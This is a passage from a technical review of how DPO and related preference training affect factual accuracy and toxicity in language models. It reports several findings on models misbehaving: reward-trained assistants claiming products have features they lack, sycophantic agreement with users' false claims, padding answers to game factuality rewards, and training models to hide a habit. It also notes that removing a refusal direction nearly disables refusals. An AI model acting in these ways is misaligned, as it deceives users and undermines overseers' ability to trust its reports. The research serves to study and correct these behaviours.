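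Preference labels can also favour length. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-70B with a standard recipe of SFT on human-written answers, followed by DPO on pairs that the SFT model had judged for how well they followed instructions. An evaluator based on GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's answers to the SFT model's 73% of the time. The DPO model's biographies were 22% longer and contained more correct facts (24.6 instead of 21.1), but also more wrong ones (35.0 instead of 26.8). On a broader set of factual requests, the share of correct facts rose from 38.6% to 41.6%, but the number of wrong facts also rose.

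### Facts that are new to the model

The obvious remedy is to train on better answers. Lin and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B on biographies. They gave the pretrained model retrieved documents, which raised its FactScore from 39.1 to 55.4. They then trained the same model on the resulting biographies, without giving it the documents.

| Training data for Llama-2-7B | FactScore | Correct / wrong facts |
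|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, both answers its own, ranked by FactScore | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, chosen answer written with documents, rejected answer its own | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate data made the model less accurate. Accuracy fell sharply with DPO, and the trained model made nearly three errors for every correct fact. Lin and colleagues explain that the documents contained facts the model had never learned. Training on them taught it to give specific details about people even when it had learned none, so it made them up.

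That is probably part of the explanation, but the chosen and rejected answers also came from different prompts, so they may have differed consistently in style and detail. The experiment doesn't rule out that the model lowered the DPO loss by learning those differences without learning any facts. Under either explanation, it is safer to generate both answers with the model being trained, using the same prompt.

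Lin and colleagues built their full method on this rule. The model first sorts instructions into those that need facts and those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig on the moon. For factual instructions, SFT uses the pretrained model's own answers instead of human ones. DPO then combines the usual preference pairs with a second set ranked by accuracy, leaving out accuracy pairs whose answers differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. Compared with the standard recipe, the 70B model's biographies had slightly more correct facts (25.9 against 24.6) and fewer wrong ones (28.5 against 35.0). The model also won 51% of comparisons on general instructions, so accuracy improved with no visible loss of helpfulness. When the DPO stage used only the accuracy pairs, the model won 41%.

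### Correct sentences in rejected answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims. Suppose the chosen answer is "The capital of Australia is Canberra. Parliament moved there in 1950" and the rejected one is "Australia lies in the Southern Hemisphere. Its capital is Sydney". The correct year is 1927. Ordinary DPO compares whole answers, so it reinforces the wrong date and penalises the true sentence about the hemisphere.

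Mask-DPO, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, introduced, leaves those two sentences out of the loss. A separate model, ANAH-v2, labels every sentence as correct or hallucinated. For each question, the sampled answer with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen one, and the answer with the smallest share becomes the rejected one. The loss is then

−log σ(βM⁺ − βM⁻)

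where M⁺ adds up log(π(s)/π₀(s)) over the correct sentences s of the chosen answer, and M⁻ does the same over the incorrect sentences of the rejected answer. Each sentence's probability still depends on everything before it, including sentences that the mask removes. In the example, M⁺ contains only the sentence about Canberra and M⁻ only the one about Sydney.

Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others from the same dataset that covered different topics. ANAH-v2 rated 49.2% of the original model's sentences as correct, compared with 68.4% after plain DPO and 77.5% after Mask-DPO. The masks account for about nine points of the 28-point gain, and ordinary DPO on well-labelled pairs accounts for most of the rest.

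However, ANAH-v2 had also labelled the training data. FactScore, which wasn't used for labelling, gave 19.4% for the original model, 23.4% for plain DPO and 25.6% for Mask-DPO. The ranking is the same, but the total gain is six points instead of 28. By this measure, correct facts per answer barely changed (5.95 before, 5.90 after), while wrong ones fell from 21.3 to 18.6. FactScore and ANAH-v2 count different units, so the two gains aren't directly comparable, but the larger one probably includes some adaptation to how ANAH-v2 labels text.

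They also repeated Lin and colleagues' test, which had gone badly, this time with masks. When only the chosen answers came from prompts that included a reference document, the ANAH-v2 score fell to 39.4%, below the original model's score. The trained model wrote far more than the original and produced almost three times as many hallucinated sentences. Training on answers from a different model, InternLM2-7B, worked better, but the score reached only 59.4%.

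Sometimes the whole rejected answer is correct. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) trained a model further on text about a set of documents and then built pairs with a reference answer as the chosen one and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two thirds of the pairs, a judge model found that the rejected answer agreed with the reference on the facts. Those pairs differed only in style, such as length and wording, and plain DPO on them suppresses knowledge the model has just acquired.

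The proposed solution is to reverse the style-only pairs, so that training favours the model's own correct answer, and to weight them so that the style signal cancels out. If two in five pairs differ in factual accuracy, those pairs keep a weight of 1 and each reversed pair gets a weight of 2/3, so the style signal adds up to 2 × 1 − 3 × 2/3 = 0. The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the style difference is the same in every pair. On a reading-comprehension benchmark that the model had to answer from memory, plain DPO did not improve accuracy, but the reversed and reweighted version did.

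### F-DPO: flipping labels and adding a margin

F-DPO (factuality-aware DPO) starts from an ordinary preference dataset and corrects the labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) used Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 pairs that people and models had judged. There is good reason to distrust Skywork's labels on questions of fact, because *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that four reward models trained on Skywork data favoured jargon and vague statements much more than people did.

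GPT-4o-mini gave every answer a label of 0 for factual or 1 for hallucinated. The instructions for this step were strict: a vague, incomplete or unverifiable answer counted as hallucinated. Another prompt asked a language model to rewrite correct answers with two or three subtle errors, while keeping them fluent and confident. These synthetic answers supplied more pairs with a clear factual difference. After balancing, the dataset had 45,000 pairs:

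- 20,000 with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one
- 15,000 with two factual answers
- 10,000 with two hallucinated answers.

No pair has a hallucinated chosen answer and a factual rejected one, because F-DPO swaps the two answers whenever this occurs. It then changes the loss to

−log σ(m − βλΔ)

where m is the DPO margin as before. Δ is the rejected answer's label minus the chosen answer's label, which after swapping is 1 if only the chosen answer is factual and 0 otherwise. The constant λ sets how much further the model must separate a true answer from a false one, and the main experiments use λ = 100. When Δ is 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

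In an example from Chaduvula and colleagues, an annotator prefers "The capital of Australia is Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to "Canberra". The chosen answer has the label 1 and the rejected one 0, so Δ = 0 − 1 = −1. F-DPO therefore swaps them, which makes "Canberra" the chosen answer and changes Δ to 1.

With β = 0.1, a common setting, m is 0 at the start of training, so the loss on this pair is −log σ(−10), or about 10, compared with 0.69 in ordinary DPO. But the gradient's weight is σ(10 − m), which starts at 0.99995 instead of 0.5, so the first step on this pair is only about twice as large as usual.

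The difference grows as training continues. Once the log-odds have moved by 22 towards "Canberra", m is 2.2. Ordinary DPO has reduced the pair's weight to 0.1 by then, but F-DPO still gives it 0.9996. The F-DPO weight falls to a half only after the log-odds have moved by 100. For a one-word answer, that means multiplying the odds by about 10⁴³, so in practice the push does not weaken. For a 500-token answer, it means an average shift of only 0.2 per token. The margin therefore lets the model move further from the reference model on exactly the pairs that are labelled as factual corrections. A developer would want this if the labels are right, but F-DPO pushes the model just as strongly towards a wrong answer if the label is wrong.

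The same arithmetic may explain why the exact value of λ matters little once it is large. With β = 0.1, λ = 20 gives a starting weight of 0.88 and λ = 50 gives 0.993, and the weight cannot exceed 1. Chaduvula and colleagues found that training with λ = 20 already worked much better than standard DPO, and that values from 50 to 100 performed about equally well.

### Results on seven models

The seven models had between 1 and 14 billion parameters and were already instruction-tuned. GPT-4o-mini graded the factual accuracy of their answers to held-out prompts on a scale from 0 to 10, and the hallucination rate is the share of answers that scored below 5.

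| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Standard DPO made five of the seven models worse, as one would expect if the original labels often reward the wrong answer. F-DPO did better than standard DPO on every model, and better than the original model on all except Gemma-2-2B. For Qwen3-8B, F-DPO reduced the hallucination rate by a factor of 5 compared with the original model and 3.6 compared with standard DPO. Its average accuracy grade was 5.26 before training, 6.14 after standard DPO and 7.90 after F-DPO.

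Most of the improvement on Qwen3-8B came from the margin. Flipping the labels without the margin lowered the hallucination rate only from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the margin without flipping lowered it to 15.0%. The margin may help even when the labels are still wrong because it gives the misleading pairs almost no weight. If the formula is applied as written to an unflipped pair, Δ is −1 and the weight starts at σ(−10), or about 0.00005. On Gemma-2-9B, flipping alone gave a slightly lower hallucination rate (6.4%) than the full method.

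The two other kinds of pair have no margin, and it isn't clear how much they help. Removing the 10,000 pairs of hallucinated answers raised the hallucination rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.8% to 2.4% but lowered that of Qwen2-7B from 8.2% to 6.2%. Qwen2.5-14B reached the same hallucination rate with half of the dataset as with all of it.

### What the scores miss

A model can raise its share of correct facts without gaining new knowledge. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, 12 of them correct. If the model drops the ten claims to which it assigns the lowest confidence, and four of those were correct, eight of the remaining ten are correct. Accuracy rises from 60% to 80%, but the answer contains four fewer correct facts. Mask-DPO shows this pattern on biographies, where the share of correct facts rose from 30% to 39% while their number fell from 16.8 to 12.2 per answer. This can still be an improvement,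 since the number of wrong facts fell by half. Lin and colleagues found that their model, like a careful writer, gave shorter answers about obscure people and detailed ones about famous people.

An answer can contain more correct facts and still be worse, because the facts may be irrelevant. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with SFT and then DPO on 3,700 pairs of answers that differed clearly in accuracy but were similar in length. Across six benchmarks, the share of correct claims rose from 45.0% to 67.8%, and the number of correct claims per answer from 23.5 to 25.7. Yet GPT-4o preferred the new answers to the original model's only 37.8% of the time. The figure was 51% after SFT alone, so the loss of quality came with DPO.

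Their experiments with online reinforcement learning suggest one way this can happen. When the reward counted only accuracy and the number of correct facts, both measures improved, but the win rate fell to 36.9% because the model padded its answers with true but barely relevant statements. In an early run, a model asked about the lawyer Leon Wildes said that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding the model for accuracy and for beating the original model's answer avoided the problem, with 68.1% of claims correct and a win rate of 54.4%.

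The main worry about F-DPO is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so a model could score higher by learning what GPT-4o-mini labels as factual. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its grades with human ones on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8. This is reassuring about the grades in general, but some of them clearly measure something other than factual accuracy. In one example, a user asks for help with breaking a government agency's encryption. The F-DPO model refuses and gets 9 out of 10 for factuality. The standard DPO model goes along with the request and gets 1, on the grounds that its answer promotes illegal acts.

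Refusals like this may account for part of the drop in "hallucinations" on the held-out Skywork prompts. Refusing or saying little can't explain the whole drop, though, because the judge's helpfulness grades on these prompts rose for all seven models. The same judge rated 42.4% of the original Qwen3-8B's answers to the Skywork prompts as hallucinated, but only 1.7% of its answers on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. This gap suggests that the Skywork prompts are unusual, or that many answers to them got low grades for reasons other than false facts. F-DPO raised the AlpacaEval rate slightly, to 3.0%.

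The synthetic errors may also be too easy to spot. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), errors that models had made naturally were harder for reward models to catch than planted ones. A model trained on planted errors might therefore learn to avoid those more than the kind it makes itself. Answer length also matters. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), model judges scored near the maximum when they compared short true and false answers from TruthfulQA, but not when the errors were a few wrong names, numbers or dates in a long text.

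Using two judges helps, but it doesn't guarantee correct labels. The factuality set in RewardBench 2 includes only items on which GPT-4o and Claude agreed. When *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious items from that set, about half had the wrong label. Human checks like the one by Tian and colleagues would be more convincing, but they are expensive. Chen and colleagues didn't use them, citing an estimate of $4 per answer.

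## Whether factual training reaches new topics and stored knowledge

Most of the accuracy gains described so far come from test questions that resemble the training questions. A model that writes more accurate biographies may have become more truthful in general or only better at biographies, and testing it on other kinds of question helps show which. Comparing its activations before and after training gives some idea of whether its stored knowledge changed.

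### From biographies to other questions

The most direct test comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 2,750 pairs of biographies each, ranked by FactScore. They used five methods: DPO, IPO, KTO, RSO (DPO with a hinge loss, which stops pushing once the margin is large enough) and CPO (a cheaper approximation of DPO). They tested the results on 44 new biographies and on three other kinds of question:

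- 100 requests to explain some topic, from a dataset called FAVA
- 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize)
- 946 questions with short answers, such as which languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child.

The table shows the DPO results in per cent. The last two rows for each model show results with a second set of pairs added to the biographies.

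| Model and training | Biographies | Topics | False premises | Short answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, original | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama-2, biographies | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Llama-2, plus single facts | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| Llama-2, plus trivia | 87.5 | 64.7 | 29.2 | 71.6 |
| Llama-3, original | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Llama-3, biographies | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
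| Llama-3, plus single facts | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |
| Llama-3, plus trivia | 91.8 | 71.7 | 50.2 | 77.9 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that accuracy outside biographies either rises slightly or falls by up to 8.47 points. That figure seems to be the fall in Llama-3's average over all four test sets after RSO. Some changes on individual test sets were much larger. Llama-3's accuracy on false premises fell from 82.9% to 47.3% after RSO. Short-answer accuracy fell in all ten combinations of model and method, while accuracy on the FAVA topics rose at least slightly in nine.

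They considered two explanations: under-alignment, where training hardly changes the model's behaviour on unfamiliar questions, and over-alignment, where it changes the behaviour in the wrong way because the model picked up some irrelevant feature of the training pairs. To decide between them, they checked how highly the original model ranked each token in a tuned model's answer, given the same preceding text. In Llama-2, tokens that had moved up the ranking were almost three times as common in biographies as in answers about FAVA topics, so they blame under-alignment.

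This fits the FAVA results, where Llama-2 gained 2.0 points after DPO, compared with 5.2 on biographies. It doesn't fit the results on false-premise questions, where Llama-3 lost 27 points, so its behaviour clearly changed. The token analysis didn't cover those questions. Biography training might teach a model to accept whatever a request assumes and supply details, which would count as over-alignment. But Llama-2 improved on the same questions, so this can't be the full explanation.

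### Adding single-fact pairs

Single facts might work better as a training signal than whole biographies, which may be too coarse. Yuan and colleagues had ChatGPT split the biographies into single facts, then asked the model they were training whether each fact was true, repeating the question several times. When the model's answers varied, they used the correct answer as the chosen one and the incorrect answer as the rejected one. This gave 2,063 extra pairs per model.

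Across the five methods, the combined training raised Llama-2's average by 5.8 points and Llama-3's by only 1.0 point. With DPO, Llama-3 was still two points below where it started. The comparison with trivia pairs about the same famous people is more informative. Trivia pairs helped most with short answers. Pairs that asked for a true-or-false verdict helped most with false premises, where the model also has to judge a statement. This looks more like practice at particular tasks than a general improvement in truthfulness.

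As the number of biography pairs grew, Llama-2's short-answer accuracy fell sharply, while its scores on longer answers soon levelled off. Pairs with a moderate difference in accuracy transferred better than pairs with a large one. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because FactScore measures agreement with Wikipedia, which may have little to do with what the model has learned. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) addresses that mismatch by filtering training data with a probe of the model's own activations, which accepted fewer claims than the external check.

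### Broader training data

The gains from Mask-DPO are more encouraging, because none of the topics in the main test appeared in training. Gu and colleagues also trained on two different sets of questions, each a third of the full size. When the set covered 894 topics with three questions each, 65.0% of the sentences in the test answers were correct, compared with 69.0% when it covered 2,682 topics with one question each. Mask-DPO also gained nine points on biographies, which were absent from training too, but masking contributed little to this gain, since the older method of Tian and colleagues gained almost eight points on the same model.

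Gu and colleagues propose that a model stores topics in a kind of graph, so that correcting one topic also corrects its neighbours. To test this, they split the training topics by their distance from the test topics, measured with Llama-3.1-8B's own vectors. Training that model on the nearer topics gave 73.4%, and training it on the farther ones gave 68.9%. When they measured distance with another model's vectors, the gap was less than one point, about the same as between two random halves. So the effect seems to spread along similarities specific to the model, though the differences are small.

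They also argue that the training changed stored knowledge, not only the probabilities of different answers. Their evidence comes from sampling many answers to each question and keeping the best.

| Answers sampled | Original model | After Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% | 70.7% |
| 16 | 73.4% | 89.8% |
| 256 | 81.0% | 94.1% |

The argument is that if DPO had only made good answers more likely, the original model should catch up as the number of samples grows. But 256 samples are too few to show this. Suppose training raises the probability of an excellent answer from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The chance of seeing it at least once in 256 samples then rises from 2.5% to 92%, even though the original model could already produce it. The table is also good evidence that DPO only made good answers more likely, because the best of 16 answers from the original model already beats a single answer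 from the trained one.

F-DPO trained on general preference pairs, the broadest data of the three. Chaduvula and colleagues tested it on 500 questions from TruthfulQA, but only with Qwen2.5-14B. The model gave the correct option the highest probability on 58.5% of questions, up from 50.0%, while standard DPO lowered this to 47.2%. The share of probability on true answers rose from 35.7% to 53.1%. When the model wrote its own answers, their overlap with the reference answers fell slightly, but this may not matter much because overlap is a poor measure of truth. A bigger concern is that two of the multiple-choice scores are identical for every model, although they should measure different things. This could mean an error in the scoring.

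The topic experiment suggests that breadth of training data probably explains part of the difference from Yuan and colleagues' results. The similarity between training and test matters too. Mask-DPO trained a model on questions about some topics, then tested it on similar questions about other topics and on biographies, which also need long answers full of facts. Accuracy rose on FAVA, the nearest equivalent among Yuan and colleagues' tests. F-DPO's test looks less similar to its training, but many of its training pairs contrasted a true answer with a copy containing planted errors, and a multiple-choice test requires much the same comparison. None of the three experiments shows that learning to prefer true answers in one format makes a model truthful in every other.

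### What post-training preserves inside the model

If factual training mostly selects among answers the model could already give, its internal record of facts should change little. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions in four respects. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3, each with the developer's Instruct version and a separate version post-trained only with SFT. The study added Qwen-1.5-0.5B and Gemma-2-9B to examine refusal, and Llama-2-7B to examine confidence.

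For knowledge, they used activation patching on pairs of statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France". The model labels each statement as true or false. Copying the activation at one layer and token from the true statement into the false one shows whether that position matters, through its effect on

log(P("TRUE") / P("FALSE"))

The important positions were nearly the same before and after post-training, with correlations of at least 0.98 across seven datasets for Llama. Du and colleagues set the lower half of the scale to zero before comparing, which hides any differences at less important positions. When they patched activations between models, those from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained one, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations usable while adding new ones that the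 base model can't use.

The truthfulness direction was the average activation on true statements minus the average on false ones. It was very similar in the base, SFT and Instruct versions. A probe trained on the Llama base model classified statements in the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own probe, differing by less than four percentage points on all six test sets. The base model's direction could also steer the Instruct model. On statements about cities, it moved the model's verdicts 90% of the way to a complete reversal, compared with 88% for the Instruct model's own direction.

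Du and colleagues found a different result for refusal, using directions extracted by contrasting harmful with harmless requests. Adding Llama Instruct's own refusal direction made it refuse all 100 harmless requests, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. Removing its own direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's direction left them at 95%. However, adding the base model's direction to the SFT version made it refuse 85% of harmless requests.

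To study confidence, Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, which make the next-token distribution sharper or flatter with little effect on which token ranks first. They selected ten per model from the last layer, based on large weights and an even effect across the vocabulary. The selected neurons were mostly the same before and after post-training and had similar properties. They therefore can't explain why post-trained models differ in confidence, and the study doesn't identify what does.

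These results cover simple statements that the models mostly classify correctly, and they provide little evidence about popular myths. They also don't isolate the effect of DPO. The SFT version of Llama uses data from the Tülu 3 recipe, whereas Meta trained the Instruct version separately, so the difference between them isn't the effect of a later preference stage.

### What changes at the DPO stage

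Models with a public checkpoint after every training stage allow a closer comparison. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) tested how well OLMo-2-7B recalls information given earlier in the prompt. Failures fell from 194 in 400 before SFT to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of a probe for the same information rose from 79% to 95% after SFT and then levelled off. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) studied a different direction in Olmo models, which tracks whether a prompt looks like a test. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the base model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.72 with the later ones (1 would mean the same direction). The similarity between the SFT and DPO checkpoints was at least 0.998.

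Neither study measured stored facts, but both suggest that SFT reorganises a model's internals much more than DPO does. Consecutive checkpoints differ in training data as well as method, so a controlled experiment is better evidence.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, tested whether DPO reduces sycophantic agreement with users' false claims. Training on 1,000 pairs built from trivia questions cut the agreement rate from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A control group had DPO on neutral pairs. Pandey also trained a probe to separate prompts in which the user is wrong from those in which the user is right, then tested whether it could tell true statements from false ones. The probe's score changed by less than 0.026 in both models, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The internal signal of an error therefore stayed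 about as readable as before, although the models agreed with false claims much less often. Pandey used only single questions, so it remains unclear whether the improvement would survive a longer argument with the user.

### Three reasons for a wrong answer

Whether preference training can repair an error depends on why the model makes it. Suppose a model answers "Canberra" when asked for Australia's capital, but agrees when a user insists that it is Sydney. The model has stored the correct fact but gives in to pressure. Pandey found a small group of attention heads in Gemma-2-2B that are responsible for resisting such pressure. Switching them off raised agreement with false claims from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging statements stayed at about 70%. DPO is well suited to this problem because training only has to make the model give, under pressure, an answer it already has.

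Preference training can also make a model misreport what it has been told. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied shopping assistants trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, not DPO. When told that a product lacked a feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had it 12% of the time before this training and 68% afterwards. Its answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it had mainly become less inclined to report what it had been told, and that its confusion about the products had not increased as much.

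A model can also hold conflicting versions of a fact. It might name Canberra as Australia's capital in a geography quiz but put the national parliament in Sydney when writing a story. The model that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity showed this kind of conflict. A preference pair can strengthen the correct version, and Yuan and colleagues' single-fact pairs target these cases. But a pair about the quiz question doesn't directly train what the model writes in the story. The correction may spread to the story, as Gu and colleagues found between related topics, but a developer has to test whether it does.

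Finally, the model may lack the fact. Asked when a little-known local politician was born, it might answer 1948, 1951 and 1956 on three attempts, all wrong. Ranking these answers can't supply the right year. A developer could add the correct year as the chosen answer, and enough training might make the model repeat it, but this wouldn't help it with other politicians. It could also encourage the model to make up facts, as Lin and colleagues found when they trained on biographies that contained unfamiliar facts. Preference training can teach the model to leave the year out or say that it doesn't know. To get the year right, the model needs text that contains it or a way to look it up.

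Sampling doesn't always tell these cases apart. Yuan and colleagues classed a fact as unknown if the model's verdict was wrong every time and as potentially known if the verdicts varied. A model guessing at random would give both verdicts at least once in ten attempts 99.8% of the time. Verdicts that are wrong every time are more likely to come from a firmly stored falsehood, or a bias towards one of the two words, than from guessing. The model may therefore have been guessing about some of the "potentially known" facts in the training pairs.

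### Testing the depth of a correction

A developer who wants to know how deep a correction goes needs to test more than the original question. To check a correction that Australia's capital is Canberra, not Sydney, the developer could adapt the tests that Slocum and colleagues used on planted facts by asking the model where a new ambassador should look for a flat, arguing for Sydney over several turns, and reading the model's activations. When Slocum and colleagues planted facts by editing the weights directly, the edits often established one consequence of a fact without the others. This would be an obvious risk with narrow preference pairs too.

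A truth probe may track plausibility instead of truth, a risk that *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) also notes. Even a confident probe reading doesn't guarantee a stable belief. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that statements differed considerably in stability even after controlling for the probability a probe assigned them.

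Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, come closest to testing beliefs before and after preference training, though with KTO rather than DPO. They first trained models on invented documents, which as a side effect made unrelated fictions seem real. The probability Qwen3-14B gave to Harry Potter being real rose from 1% to 55%. They then used KTO on conversations to teach the models to hide a habit the documents described.

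A probe from the original Qwen3-14B separated real things from fictional ones with a score of 84, where 50 is chance. The score fell to 65 after training on the documents and recovered to 75 after KTO, so later preference training partly restored a distinction it did not directly target. In Llama-3.3-70B, training on the documents barely lowered the score, and KTO did not raise it (82 before, 80 after). The recovery in Qwen may come from further training on ordinary conversations rather than from the preference labels.

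## How DPO lowers toxicity inside GPT-2 and three larger models

Toxicity is easier than truth to study inside a model because some individual neurons push the model towards abusive words, and researchers can check what DPO does to them. Lee and colleagues took the first close look in January 2024, using GPT-2-medium, and found that DPO left those neurons intact and that the model learned to avoid activating them. Later researchers agree that the neurons remain but dispute how much of the drop in toxicity comes from avoiding them.

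### Neurons that promote toxic words

Lee and colleagues trained their toxicity probe, which was 94% accurate, on the last layer's residual stream, using 561,808 online comments. To find the neurons that write along the probe's direction, they compared that direction with the value vectors of all 98,304 MLP neurons and kept the 128 neurons whose value vectors were closest to it.

When a neuron with activation m adds mv to the residual stream, it multiplies the model's score for each possible next word w by

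exp(m e_w · v)

provided that later layers leave the addition alone. Here e_w is the model's own vector for the word, and the model rescales the scores afterwards so that the probabilities add up to one. With m = 2 and e_w · v = 0.5, the word's score rises by a factor of 2.7. For neuron 770 in layer 19, the words that gain most are swear words, "garbage" and "trash". A neuron in layer 12 favours "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant" instead.

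Lee and colleagues gave the model 1,199 openings that tend to provoke abuse and scored the continuations for toxicity with Perspective API, an automated detector. The original model averaged 0.453. Subtracting a multiple of neuron 770's value vector from the last layer lowered this to 0.305, so the vector affects how toxic the output is. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 21.7 to 23.3.

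### What DPO changed and what it left alone

The training data were 24,576 pairs of continuations to sentences from Wikipedia. GPT-2 generated the chosen continuation by always taking its most probable next token. It generated the rejected one while a technique called PPLM adjusted its activations to make the text more toxic according to the probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs. The average toxicity score fell to 0.208, and perplexity was again about 23.3.

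These pairs are much cleaner than human preference data because both answers come from the same model and differ mainly in toxicity. The same probe steered the rejected answers and identified the toxic neurons, so the data and the analysis share one definition of toxicity. Both properties make the effect of DPO easier to see, but the mechanism may be more complicated when pairs also differ in length, helpfulness and tone.

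DPO hardly changed the weights, including the toxic neurons' keys and values. Every parameter vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its old value, which alone would allow a turn of up to eight degrees, but the average norm difference was also below 0.00001. This suggests that, of the three routes in the opening two-number example, DPO takes the one in which the incoming stream shifts so that the neuron does not fire.

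### How tiny changes add up

Each neuron activates when the stream lies in a region set by the neuron's key. Lee and colleagues compared the two models' streams just before the MLP in layer 19. After DPO, the streams had moved out of the region that activates neuron 770, and the movement was similar across prompts, almost as though the model had added one fixed direction. The toxic neurons' average activations also fell. Part of that fall may reflect milder text, because each model seems to have written the 20 tokens over which its activations were averaged.

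The shift came from small changes to many value vectors in earlier layers. Most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contributed to it because GPT-2's activation function, GELU, gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero, and most neurons are inactive on any given token. Multiplying a change in a value vector by a negative activation reverses its direction, so the change moves the residual stream in the direction of the shift.

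Suppose a toxic neuron has the key (1, 0) and the incoming stream is (0.3, 1). The dot product is 0.3, so the neuron fires. Now suppose 10,000 neurons in earlier layers each have an activation of −0.1, and DPO adds (0.0005, 0) to each of their value vectors. Each neuron changes the first number in the stream by −0.1 × 0.0005 = −0.00005, and together they change it by −0.5. The stream is now (−0.2, 1) and the dot product is −0.2, so the toxic neuron barely activates, even though its own key and value have not changed. GPT-2-medium has almost 78,000 neurons before layer 19, so even smaller changes to each value vector could have the same effect.

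When Lee and colleagues made the toxic vectors active again, toxicity rose back to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO. They concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce toxic text without removing it, which helps to explain why further training can undo alignment so easily. The reversal is good evidence that the toxic vectors still work, but weaker evidence that DPO lowered toxicity mainly by avoiding them, because activating them strongly enough could restore toxic output whatever had reduced it.

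### How much the toxic neurons explain

Lee also worked on *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024, revised 2025), which corrected this account. The team trained GPT-2-medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on the same pairs, then used activation patching to test the toxic neurons alone. In each original model, they set the 256 neurons closest to the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO and changed nothing else. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these neurons' activations, the patch should have reduced toxicity almost as much as DPO did.

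The patch achieved 23.9% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, 3.1% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma. A narrower definition counted only neurons whose value vectors visibly promoted toxic words, which left 3 to 59 per model. Patching those achieved 19.7% of the reduction in GPT-2 and less than 2% in each of the larger models. The original explanation therefore accounts for part of DPO's effect in GPT-2 but very little of it in Llama and Gemma.

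The toxic neurons still account for a disproportionate share of the effect. In GPT-2, the 256 toxic neurons make up about 0.26% of all neurons, but their share of the effect is roughly 90 times as large. Even in Gemma, it is more than 20 times as large as their share of the neurons.

Duan, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Projecting Out the Malice*, found something similar without using DPO. They switched off the 500 most toxic value vectors, which lowered toxicity by only 0.08 in GPT-2-medium and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B. Lee and colleagues got a large drop from a single vector, but their test measured something different. They subtracted the vector from the last layer, which cancels toxic contributions along that direction, whichever neurons made them. Switching off a neuron removes only its own contribution, and other neurons can still contribute along the same direction. According to Duan and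 colleagues, even a vector that normally promotes harmless words can promote toxic ones when its activation is negative.

### Four ways for a neuron to become less toxic

To find the rest of DPO's effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much every MLP neuron wrote along the toxicity direction. If t is that direction, scaled to length 1, a neuron's toxic contribution is

m (v · t)

where m is its average activation and v its value vector. DPO lowered this contribution in 52 to 58% of neurons and raised it in the rest. The overall reduction was what remained after these opposing changes had largely cancelled out.

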